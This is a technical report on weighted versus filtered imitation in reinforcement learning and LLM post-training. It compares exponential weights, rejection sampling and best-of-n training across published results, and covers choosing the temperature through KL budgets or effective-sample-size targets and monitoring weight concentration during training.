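*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020) compares weighting with filtering on recorded data from simulated bodies and robot arms. A critic network estimates each action's advantage over what the controller being trained would do. One version weights each recorded action by the exponential of its advantage, capped at 20. Another gives equal weight to every action with a positive advantage and discards the rest. A stricter filter keeps an action only if the critic scores it above the best of several actions sampled from the controller.

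The table groups 16 of the tasks and gives average scores. The grouping and averages are this report's own. The humanoid tasks are to run, follow a corridor, jump gaps and avoid walls. The last group has two tasks for a mechanical manipulator and four for a simulated rodent.

| Tasks | Equal weights | Exponential weights | Filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six easier control tasks | 387 | 695 | 745 | 764 |
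| Four humanoid tasks | 222 | 618 | 334 | 184 |
| Six other difficult tasks | 371 | 567 | 506 | 483 |

The filter beat exponential weights on nine of the 16 tasks, but it won by much smaller margins than it lost by. In the humanoid corridor, exponential weights scored 918 and the filter 484. On the simplest task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the filter scored 860 and exponential weights 664. The two performed about equally well on four further tasks with a robot arm and cameras.

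The paper's explanation is that easy tasks need only a few good examples, so removing poor actions helps, whereas a humanoid has so many joints that the controller needs much more data. On the humanoid running task, the filter kept only 10–12% of the actions and scored 412, while the stricter filter kept 2–5% and scored 226. Exponential weights scored 586, and imitating everything scored 382.

We can't tell from these results whether the smooth shape of the exponential weights mattered or only the amount of data they kept. A filter with a lower threshold, keeping perhaps half of the humanoid actions, would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper tests only thresholds that discard every action the critic rates below the controller's own. The exponential and filtered controllers also use the critic to choose among sampled actions when they run, which may hide some of the difference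 between their training rules. The controllers trained with equal weights have no critic and can't do this, which may account for part of their lower scores.

### Imitating the best response

The closest comparison for language models comes from He and colleagues, whose main experiments included both Direct Advantage Regression, their weighted method, and repeated supervised training on the best of n responses, with the same AI-generated rewards. The table compares the two by win rate and average response length in characters.

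| Task | Win rate, weighted | Win rate, best-of-n | Length, weighted | Length, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 98.27% | 98.07% | 250 | 409 |
| Helpfulness | 92.67% | 88.26% | 362 | 502 |
| Harmlessness | 85.84% | 84.37% | 51 | 51 |

The win rates for summaries are effectively equal. The gap of 4.4 points on helpfulness is several times the variation between runs, and the gap on harmlessness is small but probably real. The difference in length may matter more, because a summary that is 64% longer for the same win rate is usually worse. According to He and colleagues, the extra length is a sign that best-of-n training over-optimized the reward.

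They attribute the result to their penalties for moving away from the reference and current models. Another possible cause is that best-of-n training selects more strongly. With four responses per prompt and normally distributed rewards, imitating the best one raises the average reward by 1.03σ per round. Their weights, which act almost like a filter because of the cap, raise it by about 0.74σ (own calculation, leaving out the reference-model factor). Over many rounds, stronger selection also favours other traits the scorer rewards, such as length. Comparing the two methods at equal reward, instead of at each method's best checkpoint, would show whether the weights helped.

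In the second experiment, best-of-n training barely improved the MT-Bench score, from 8.40 to 8.42, while the weighted method scored 8.53. The two methods produced responses of about the same length.

*Digi-Q* (2025) found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. It trains agents to operate Android phones, using a critic trained on recorded task attempts. On web shopping tasks, it compared three ways of training an agent with the same critic.

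| Method | Success rate | KL divergence from the recorded behaviour (per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 25.0% | 0 |
| Exponential weights | 19.4% | 2.84 |
| Policy gradient | 37.5% | 7.15 |
| Imitating the best of 16 actions | 58.0% | 3.28 |

The best-of-16 method samples 16 candidate actions for each screen from a model that copies the recorded behaviour. It imitates the candidate that the critic rates highest, provided that candidate's advantage is positive. Exponential weighting uses only the recorded action. This difference probably explains most of the gap, since the success rate rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16. A fair test of the weights would apply them to the same 16 candidates.

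In the paper's own measurements, the exponentially weighted agent moved almost as far from the recorded behaviour as the best-of-16 agent did, yet it performed worse than the recordings. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that exponential weighting failed because it was too conservative. The agent seems to have moved in an unhelpful direction, which could happen if a few recorded actions had very large weights or if the critic overrated some of them.

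### Rejection sampling on reasoning problems

Filtered imitation on maths problems with checkable answers is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and the model trains on the correct ones before writing new solutions. With pass/fail rewards, exponential weights at a low temperature have almost the same effect as this filtering, so the more important comparison is with methods that also push the model away from wrong answers.

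Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, made this comparison with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each round used 1,024 problems with four solutions each. The table gives average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
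| Rejection sampling (RAFT) | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Rejection sampling with clipped ratios (RAFT++) | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Policy gradient without a baseline (Reinforce) | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce, skipping uniform groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

Plain rejection sampling gets most of the improvement. RAFT++ adds a correction for changes in the model during a round. It multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and stops increasing a token's probability once this ratio passes a limit. This brings it within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one. Using the ratio without the limit did worse than plain rejection sampling.

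Training on wrong answers helped only under some conditions. Reinforce gives a correct answer a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and on the Llama model it did worse than training on correct answers alone. The largest improvement to Reinforce came from skipping problems on which all four solutions were wrong. Rejection sampling also skips these problems because it trains only on correct answers. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little.

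Training on correct answers alone also reduced the variety of the model's output. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible tokens, fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed markedly after about 100 rounds, and GRPO eventually overtook it. When they raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 for the Llama model, entropy stayed more stable and the later results improved. This suggests that the loss of variety was at least partly holding the model back.

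*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the loss. It treats reasoning as a chain of steps, some easy for the model and some hard. In this setting, each policy-gradient update makes hard steps less likely relative to easy ones, and rejection sampling widens the gap further. Suggested remedies include discarding correct solutions that are already very likely under the model and adding a KL penalty.

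Exponential weights wouldn't solve this problem, because they are also never negative. A higher temperature would slow the narrowing by giving wrong answers some weight, but the model would then imitate them. According to Le Roux and colleagues, training without negative examples is stable but keeps the target closer to the sampling policy, which limits how much the model can improve before the developer has to collect new responses. It also wastes the computing time spent on failed attempts, and on hard problems most attempts fail.

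### Why agent developers often choose filters

Filters are popular partly because they are convenient. *DigiRL* (2024), a predecessor of *Digi-Q*, starts from exponential weights and replaces them with a hard filter on the advantage to avoid tuning β.

*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* gives evidence that exponential weighting can be hard to tune. It tested nine versions on three robot-control tasks, varying the inverse temperature and how the code scaled or clipped advantages. One version had the highest score on a walking task (4,509) but the lowest on a hopping task, where it scored 26 and the best version scored 3,622. Another version did well on all three tasks, but a version's rank on one task did not reliably predict its rank on the others. This made it hard to choose a default in advance, so the remaining experiments used a filter.

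A filter has its own weakness, because a small error in an estimated advantage can decide whether it keeps or drops an example. In the same study, the critic gave a negative advantage to more than half of the data on a typical task, and to up to 90% in some cases. Many of the advantages were close to zero, so small errors in the estimate changed their sign. Such errors hardly change an example's exponential weight.

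As the temperature approaches zero, exponential weights approach zero for actions with negative advantages but grow at different rates for those with positive advantages. In the limit, training imitates only the best action unless a cap makes the large weights equal. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) uses this limit to justify a filter that keeps all better-than-average actions. That justification holds only with such a cap, but the paper also proves, without using the limit, that imitating only these actions improves on the original policy.

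*WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling to train small Qwen3.5 agents to answer questions by searching documents, solve maths problems with code, and solve chess puzzles. The agents make eight attempts per task and are trained on those that a checker accepts. Kim, Lee and colleagues chose this method because earlier work found such methods simpler and more stable than policy gradients. *WHALE* doesn't compare filtering with weighting, because its main subject is how to alternate this training with improvements to the software around the model.

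In the maths experiments, a pass/fail filter taught the model to finish its solutions within the length limit more often, without any explicit reward for brevity. At first, 96% of responses were cut off because they were too long. Only solutions that finished could be correct, so training on the correct ones reduced that share to 31%. Accuracy on competition problems reached 15.4%.

### When the scorer makes mistakes

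If scoring errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, a response's expected true quality is a linear function of its score, so any of the four methods that reach the same average score also reach the same average quality (own derivation). Exponential weights have a slight advantage because they reach that score with the least divergence.

Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but the scorer mistakenly gives it a reward 5σ above the mean. The table shows these bad responses' share of the total weight, with the same settings as the first table (own calculation).

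| Method | Share of weight on the bad responses |
|---|---|
| Exponential weights, β = σ/2 | 75% |
| Linear weights | 5.7% |
| Best-of-27 imitation | 2.7% |
| Top 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Exponential weights, β = σ/2, cap of 20 | 0.6% |

The capped version gains only 1.26σ on ordinary responses, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison, but it shows how much protection a cap provides.

A low ESS allows larger scoring errors as well as noisier gradients. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a penalty based partly on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1 when the weights average 1. This divergence limits how much accuracy a reward model can lose when a policy moves away from the reward model's training data. In large samples, 1 plus the divergence equals n/ESS, where n is the number of responses. The average error under the target can therefore be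 at most √(n/ESS) times the typical error in the data. This factor is 7.4 for the exponential weights in the first table and 3.7 for the linear ones (own calculation).

Best-of-n selection can also over-optimize an imperfect reward model when n is large, according to earlier theoretical results described in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). The paper describes a chi-squared penalty as one remedy.

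With ordinary reward models, the choice between keeping the good examples and weighting them may matter less than the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the true reward best-of-n selection could gain rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of preference comparisons. Exponential weights, applied to 8,192 responses per prompt, followed the same pattern. The experiment reweighted existing responses without training a model on them, so it doesn't include the noise from a low ESS.

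Luck can mislead both methods even when the scorer is accurate. *Critic Regularized Regression* gives an example with a risky option, whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe option, whose reward is always 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded choices are of the risky option, so the average reward is 0.63. Imitating only the highest rewards teaches the controller to always take the risky option, which lowers the average to 0.50. Exponential weights at β = 0.2 give 0.65, and keeping every above-average reward gives 0.70 (own calculations). The reliable solution is to score each option by its average reward. For a language model, this could mean sampling several continuations of a partial solution and averaging their results, so that one lucky guess doesn't count as good reasoning.

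### Which method suits which case

With pass/fail rewards and fresh samples, filtered imitation is the sensible default. Exponential weighting differs only in giving failures a small weight, and it requires tuning a temperature. If progress slows because the model's answers have become too similar, the evidence from Xiong and colleagues favours adding carefully selected negative examples over changing how the positive ones are weighted.

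Filtering also works well on a fixed dataset with pass/fail rewards, as long as enough responses pass. If few pass, the main limit is the number of different successful responses, which non-negative weights cannot increase.

Exponential weights work best when rewards are graded and samples are fresh. Applying mild weights over several rounds uses most of each batch and moves the model no further than necessary. Best-of-n imitation is a reasonable alternative with small groups, but a developer should check whether length or another side effect grows with the reward.

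For graded rewards on fixed data, the choice between filtering and weighting depends on how large a gain the developer wants. For gains up to about half a standard deviation, the methods use the data about equally well, and exponential weights diverge least from the original data. For a gain of two standard deviations, a filter or linear weights give three to four times the effective sample size (ESS) of exponential weights. The filter's threshold should leave enough data for the task, since in the humanoid results a filter that kept only a tenth of the examples did badly.

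If an unreliable scorer occasionally gives bad responses very high scores, a filter or a weight cap is the better choice. If its errors are small and fall around the filter's threshold, the better choice is weights that rise gradually, or a threshold placed where few responses lie.

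## How should the temperature be chosen and monitored?

A developer can set the temperature β directly, or choose how concentrated the weights may become and have the training code find the temperature that produces that limit. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and take smaller steps when they are concentrated.

### A fixed value from a sweep

The simplest procedure is to train at several temperatures and keep the one with the best held-out results. Published values are a poor starting point because they depend on the reward scale, and sometimes on how the paper defines the parameter. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) multiplies the advantage by β, so its β is an inverse temperature. *CAWR* (Hu, 2025) builds on that algorithm and trains simulated robots at a temperature of 1/3 on eight datasets and 1/5 on a ninth.

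The table shows the effective sample size (ESS) we calculated for our eight responses at three published temperatures and on three reward scales, without capping the weights.

| Temperature | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Standardized rewards | Rewards from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Peng and colleagues, He and colleagues) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 (Hu) | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 (Kaddour) | 7.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

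The reward scale can differ between models even when the reward model stays the same. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one reward model to train two versions of Qwen3-14B, and set a typical reward scale of 3.03 for the base version and 1.21 for the instruction-tuned one. A temperature tuned on the base version would be about 2.5 times too high for the instruction-tuned one.

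*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that implicit Q-learning's total return fell by 17.2% without reward normalization. This is only indirect evidence about the temperature, because the reward scale also affects how well the algorithm learns its value estimates.

A more portable procedure is to measure the reward spread σ on a sample of responses, then try temperatures β of 4σ, 2σ, σ and σ/2. The developer should repeat the measurement during training. If β starts equal to σ and stays fixed while σ halves, β becomes 2σ, and the ESS rises from 37% to 78% of the responses for normally distributed rewards (own calculation).

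### A KL budget

Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, point out that the strength of the KL penalty is hard to choose because the relative scale of the reward and the penalty is arbitrary. They instead set a limit ε on the KL divergence of the target from the sampling policy. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) also replaces a hand-tuned temperature with such a limit, and *SPO* (2024) reports that a limit is less sensitive to the reward scale in practice.

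The temperature that spends exactly this budget minimizes

g(β) = β·ε + β·log(average of exp(A/β))

where A is the advantage and the average runs over responses from the sampling policy. (These papers write η for the temperature.) To see why this works, differentiate g. The slope is

ε − KL(β)

where KL(β) is the target's divergence at temperature β. When β is too low, the divergence exceeds the budget and g falls as β rises. When β is too high, g rises. The function has a single minimum, so a simple search finds it.

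For normally distributed rewards, the logarithm equals σ²/(2β²), and the minimum is at

β = σ/√(2ε)

Substituting this into the earlier formulas gives an average gain of σ·√(2ε) and an ESS of exp(−2ε) times the number of responses (own calculation).

| Budget (nats) | Temperature | Gain in average reward | ESS as a share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1σ | 0.14σ | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.24σ | 0.45σ | 82% |
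| 0.5 | σ | σ | 37% |
| 2 | σ/2 | 2σ | 1.8% |

For normal rewards, setting a divergence budget is therefore the same as standardizing the rewards and fixing the temperature. For other distributions the two methods differ, but the budget still controls the divergence exactly. With our eight responses, a budget of 0.1 gives β = 0.41 and an ESS of 6.6.

The result also depends on how the algorithm averages over prompts. In Abdolmaleki and colleagues' work, a robot's states take the place of prompts. They take the logarithm separately for each state, then average the logarithms, and use one temperature for all states. States with more varied rewards therefore account for more of the budget. If half the prompts have a reward spread of 0.05 and the other half 0.2, the second half accounts for 94% of the budget (own calculation).

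*V-MPO* (2019) averages over all states and actions before taking the logarithm, so changes in the relative weight of each state also use up the budget. This has little effect when the inputs are advantages but a large effect when they are raw rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for mean rewards across prompts and 0.1 for rewards within a prompt, only a fifth of the budget goes to choosing better responses to each prompt (own calculation).

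The version that treats each prompt separately needs several responses per prompt. With only one, the logarithm of the average is A/β, so the second term of g no longer depends on β and g is minimized at a temperature of zero. The minimum is also at zero when all rewards tie, or when the KL budget exceeds the largest divergence the responses allow. The weights on eight responses can diverge from uniform by at most log 8, or 2.08 nats, and if four of the eight are correct and the rest wrong, the limit is 0.69 nats. Code that uses a KL budget therefore needs a minimum temperature.

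Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same optimization settings for all their control tasks, including a humanoid with 56 joint movements, except for the number of samples collected between updates. This suggests that a budget transfers well between tasks. But their algorithm also limits how far the controller can change when it is fitted to the weighted samples, so the temperature rule may not be the only reason the same settings worked across tasks.

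### A target effective sample size

A developer who cares most about noise can choose a target ESS and use bisection to find the temperature that produces it. Bisection works because lowering the temperature never raises the ESS. The search starts with one temperature that is too low and one that is too high, tests a value between them, and repeats on the half of the range that contains the right temperature.

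Suppose we want four effective examples out of our eight responses. The ESS is 1.3 at β = 0.05 and 7.7 at β = 1. Testing the geometric mean of the two ends each time gives

| Temperature tested | 0.224 | 0.106 | 0.154 | 0.185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 4.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

and the search settles at about 0.18 (own calculation). The weights take almost no time to compute compared with a training step, so the cost is negligible.

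For normally distributed rewards, an ESS target is equivalent to a KL budget. An ESS of 50%, for example, corresponds to a budget of 0.35 nats. The two differ when rewards are tied. If seven of eight answers are correct, the ESS can't fall below seven at any temperature, so a target of four drives β to zero.

### A limit on the largest weight

Hu and colleagues choose the temperature based on the largest weight it produces. They weight the tokens within a response rather than whole responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, even though some tokens matter more than others. Hu and colleagues use the reward model's gradient to estimate how much the GRPO update at each token would raise the reward. They then divide these estimates by a temperature, exponentiate them and scale the results so that the weights average 1.

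The estimates vary in size between responses and during training, so a fixed temperature would concentrate the weights too much in some responses and too little in others. The algorithm therefore standardizes the estimates within each response and searches for the lowest temperature of at least 1 that keeps every weight between 1/λ and λ. It uses a temperature of 1 if that satisfies the limits. Otherwise, it doubles the temperature until the limits hold, then narrows the interval with 40 bisection steps.

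The table compares three limits on Qwen3-14B-Base, averaged over three training runs. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give win rates against another model's responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (equal weights) | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| λ = 2 | 41.5% | 34.5% | 7.77 |
| λ = 4 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| λ = 8 | 46.0% | 37.6% | 7.98 |
| λ = 4, weights shuffled among tokens | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |

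All three limits beat equal weighting, and the middle one did best. The shuffled version had the same concentration as λ = 4 but did worse than equal weighting, as we'd expect if concentration adds noise and helps only when the weights are informative. Hu and colleagues don't compare their search with a fixed temperature, so whether adapting the temperature helps remains untested.

This kind of limit raises the temperature, which flattens all the weights, whereas a weight cap lowers only the highest. One extreme score can therefore change the relative weights of all the other responses. For our eight responses, an upper limit of four times the average weight gives β = 0.13. If the scorer mistakenly gave the best response 1.8 instead of 0.8, β would rise to 0.68. That response would still have half the total weight, but the ratio of the runner-up's weight to the worst response's would fall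 from 42 to 2.1 (own calculation).

### The same eight responses under each rule

The next table compares the three rules on our eight graded responses. The last column applies them to a different group of eight, in which the one correct answer has reward 1 and the others have reward 0 (own calculation).

| Rule | Temperature | ESS | Best response's share | Average reward of the target | Correct answer's share, pass/fail group |
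|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 0.1 | 0.41 | 6.6 | 24% | 0.58 | 29% |
| ESS of 4 | 0.18 | 4.0 | 41% | 0.67 | 46% |
| Largest weight 4 times the average | 0.13 | 3.1 | 50% | 0.70 | 50% |

With pass/fail rewards, every rule leaves at least half of the weight on wrong answers, because it treats the single correct answer as an outlier. The rules are therefore better suited to graded rewards.

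### Keeping the weights and shrinking the step

The remaining option is to accept concentrated weights and lower the learning rate when they occur. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of weight, used in asynchronous training. There, slightly outdated copies of a model generate responses while the main copy trains, which avoids idle hardware. To correct for the mismatch, each response gets a weight equal to its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. As the copies become more outdated, the weight concentrates on a few responses.

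Their rule multiplies the learning rate by

√(ESS share of this batch / ESS share when the copies are up to date)

The square root comes from a common rule of thumb for Adam-type optimizers, under which a batch four times as large allows twice the learning rate. Applying it here treats the ESS as the real batch size. The reference value in the denominator comes from the first step or steps of a run with up-to-date copies. It was 1.0 on most tasks but 0.55 on a task with long responses and tool use, because generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same response even when the model is the same.

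The table compares ordinary synchronous training with their asynchronous method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Task | Synchronous accuracy | GPU hours | Asynchronous accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 143 | 41.9% | 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 134 | 71.6% | 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 420 | 27.8% | 169 |

These results also rely on capping the ratios at 8 and on a new baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance. In a separate test on MATH-500, adding either the learning-rate rule or the baseline to the cap made training more stable and improved accuracy, and adding both worked best. A fixed learning rate one tenth as high also reduced the risk of collapse, but the model learned more slowly and reached a lower final accuracy. This comparison is good evidence for shrinking only the unreliable steps.

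The rule is harder to justify for reward weights than for probability ratios. A low ESS among the ratios is an unwanted side effect of outdated copies, but among reward weights it is partly the result of the selection the developer asked for. At a fixed temperature, the ESS share may also be similar in most batches, and the rule would then simply lower the learning rate throughout. In our example at β = 0.1, it would multiply the rate by about 0.54 (own calculation, with equal weights as the reference).

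Worse, the rule would produce its largest step on a batch of pass/fail responses that are all wrong, because their equal rewards give the maximum effective sample size (ESS). A developer who adopts the rule should first drop groups whose rewards are all equal.

### Noisy rewards call for a higher temperature

Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality, with spread σ, and an independent error, with spread ν. The weight is then the product of exp(quality/β) and exp(error/β). The second factor has nothing to do with quality, so in a large sample the average true gain is still σ²/β. But the errors make the weights more unequal:

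ESS/n = exp(−(σ² + ν²)/β²)

The table shows the cost for σ = 0.2 (own calculation, assuming that quality and errors are normally distributed).

| Error spread ν | ESS at β = 0.2 | True gain at β = 0.2 | Temperature that keeps the ESS at 37% | True gain at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
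| 0.4 | 0.7% | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The signal-to-noise calculation in the section on baselines gave β = σ as the best temperature for plain exponential weights on the first training step. With scoring errors, the best temperature becomes √(σ² + ν²), the spread of the observed scores (own derivation). Standardizing the scores and setting β to 1 therefore gives this temperature for a single prompt.

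Different prompts need different adjustments, because the scores for some are mostly noise. If the developer wants the largest total gain for a given total KL divergence, the best temperature for each prompt is proportional to

(σ² + ν²)/σ²

which is the observed variance divided by the part that reflects real differences (own derivation). With ν = 0.05, this factor is 1.06 for a prompt with σ = 0.2 and 7.25 for one with σ = 0.02. Standardization within each group does the opposite. Hu and colleagues use a simple partial safeguard in their GRPO rewards: the divisor is the group's standard deviation, but never less than half of the preset reward scale.

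A developer can estimate ν by scoring a few hundred responses twice, since the variance of the difference between the two scores is 2ν². If the scorer always gives a response the same score, a second scorer can reveal some of its errors, but not those that both make. Averaging several independent scores reduces ν. In the third row of the table, averaging four scores would halve ν and raise the ESS at β = 0.2 from 14% to 29% (own calculation).

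These calculations support the advice from He and colleagues to raise the temperature when the scorer is unreliable. The researchers give the same advice when the developer has little confidence in the dataset. Their experiments varied the temperature but not the scorer's quality, so this advice rests more on theory than on a direct test. They also recommend giving the reference model a larger share of the regularization when the model needs to change little, such as when fine-tuning a model that already follows instructions.

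### Poor data is a different problem

Hu's *CAWR* studies "corrupted" data, meaning datasets with many poor actions rather than wrong rewards. Poor actions can pull the controller away from good ones even when their weights are small, if there are enough of them. The pull is strongest when the loss is the squared distance between the controller's action and the recorded one, because the gradient then grows with that distance.

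Hu tests two remedies. One replaces the squared distance with a loss that grows more slowly for distant actions. The other samples training examples with a probability that rises with their advantage. On recordings of a half-trained one-legged hopper, the standard method scored 59 on a scale where an expert scores 100. The best score was 76 when only the loss changed and 89 when only the sampling changed. The best combination of the two reached 96, but the same loss with another sampling rule scored only 30. Each figure is the highest score reached up to that point in training, averaged over three runs, so the final controllers may be worse than these scores suggest.

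The sampling remedy may work partly by lowering the temperature, β. In Hu's algorithm, the same exponential factor can set both an action's chance of being sampled and its weight in the loss. The action's total influence is then the square of that factor, which is the same as halving β, apart from the cap's effect (own analysis). Hu did not test a range of temperatures, so a lower β with ordinary sampling might have produced some of the same improvement.

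If the scores are accurate but most of the examples are bad, lowering the temperature or adding a filter reduces the bad examples' influence. If the scores are unreliable, the temperature should be raised, because a lower one gives more weight to scoring errors. A developer can tell the two cases apart by reading a sample of the highest-weighted responses. If they are good, the temperature can safely be lowered as long as enough good responses still contribute to training.

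### What to log during training

Concentration can give early warning of a failure. In the unstable runs that Huang and colleagues examined, the ESS collapsed shortly before the model's KL divergence from the outdated copies jumped and its accuracy dropped. They calculated the ESS from the uncapped ratios, although training used the capped ones. It makes sense to use uncapped values for reward weights too, because capping can keep the ESS high even when a few examples hold most of the uncapped weight.

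The following measurements can all be computed from the rewards and weights that the training code already has. The suggested changes follow from the calculations in this and earlier sections.

| Measurement | Reading | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| ESS per group | Near 1 in most groups, with graded rewards | Raise β, or check the scorer for extreme values |
| ESS per group | Near the group size in most groups | Check for tied rewards; if the rewards do differ, lower β |
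| ESS per batch | Low, although the groups look healthy | Subtract a baseline for each prompt, or normalize within groups |
| ESS per batch | Low, and low within groups too | Raise β first; use larger batches or a lower learning rate if the selection is intended |
| Largest share of the weight | One response repeatedly dominates a batch | Read the response; correct the score if it is wrong, otherwise add a cap or raise β |
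| Fraction at the cap | A third or more of the examples | Raise β or standardize the rewards, unless the developer wants a filter |
| Fraction at the cap | Nearly all of the examples | Check for a missing baseline |
| Share of weight per prompt | Rises with the prompt's average reward | Subtract each prompt's mean, or normalize within groups |
| Share of weight per prompt | Rises with the prompt's reward spread | Normalize within groups |

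It is best to check each prompt's share of the total weight before changing the temperature, because raising β could hide a missing baseline by weakening the selection within every prompt. The average reward should also be logged both with and without the weights. If the two averages are almost equal, the weights have very little effect, even if the ESS looks healthy.
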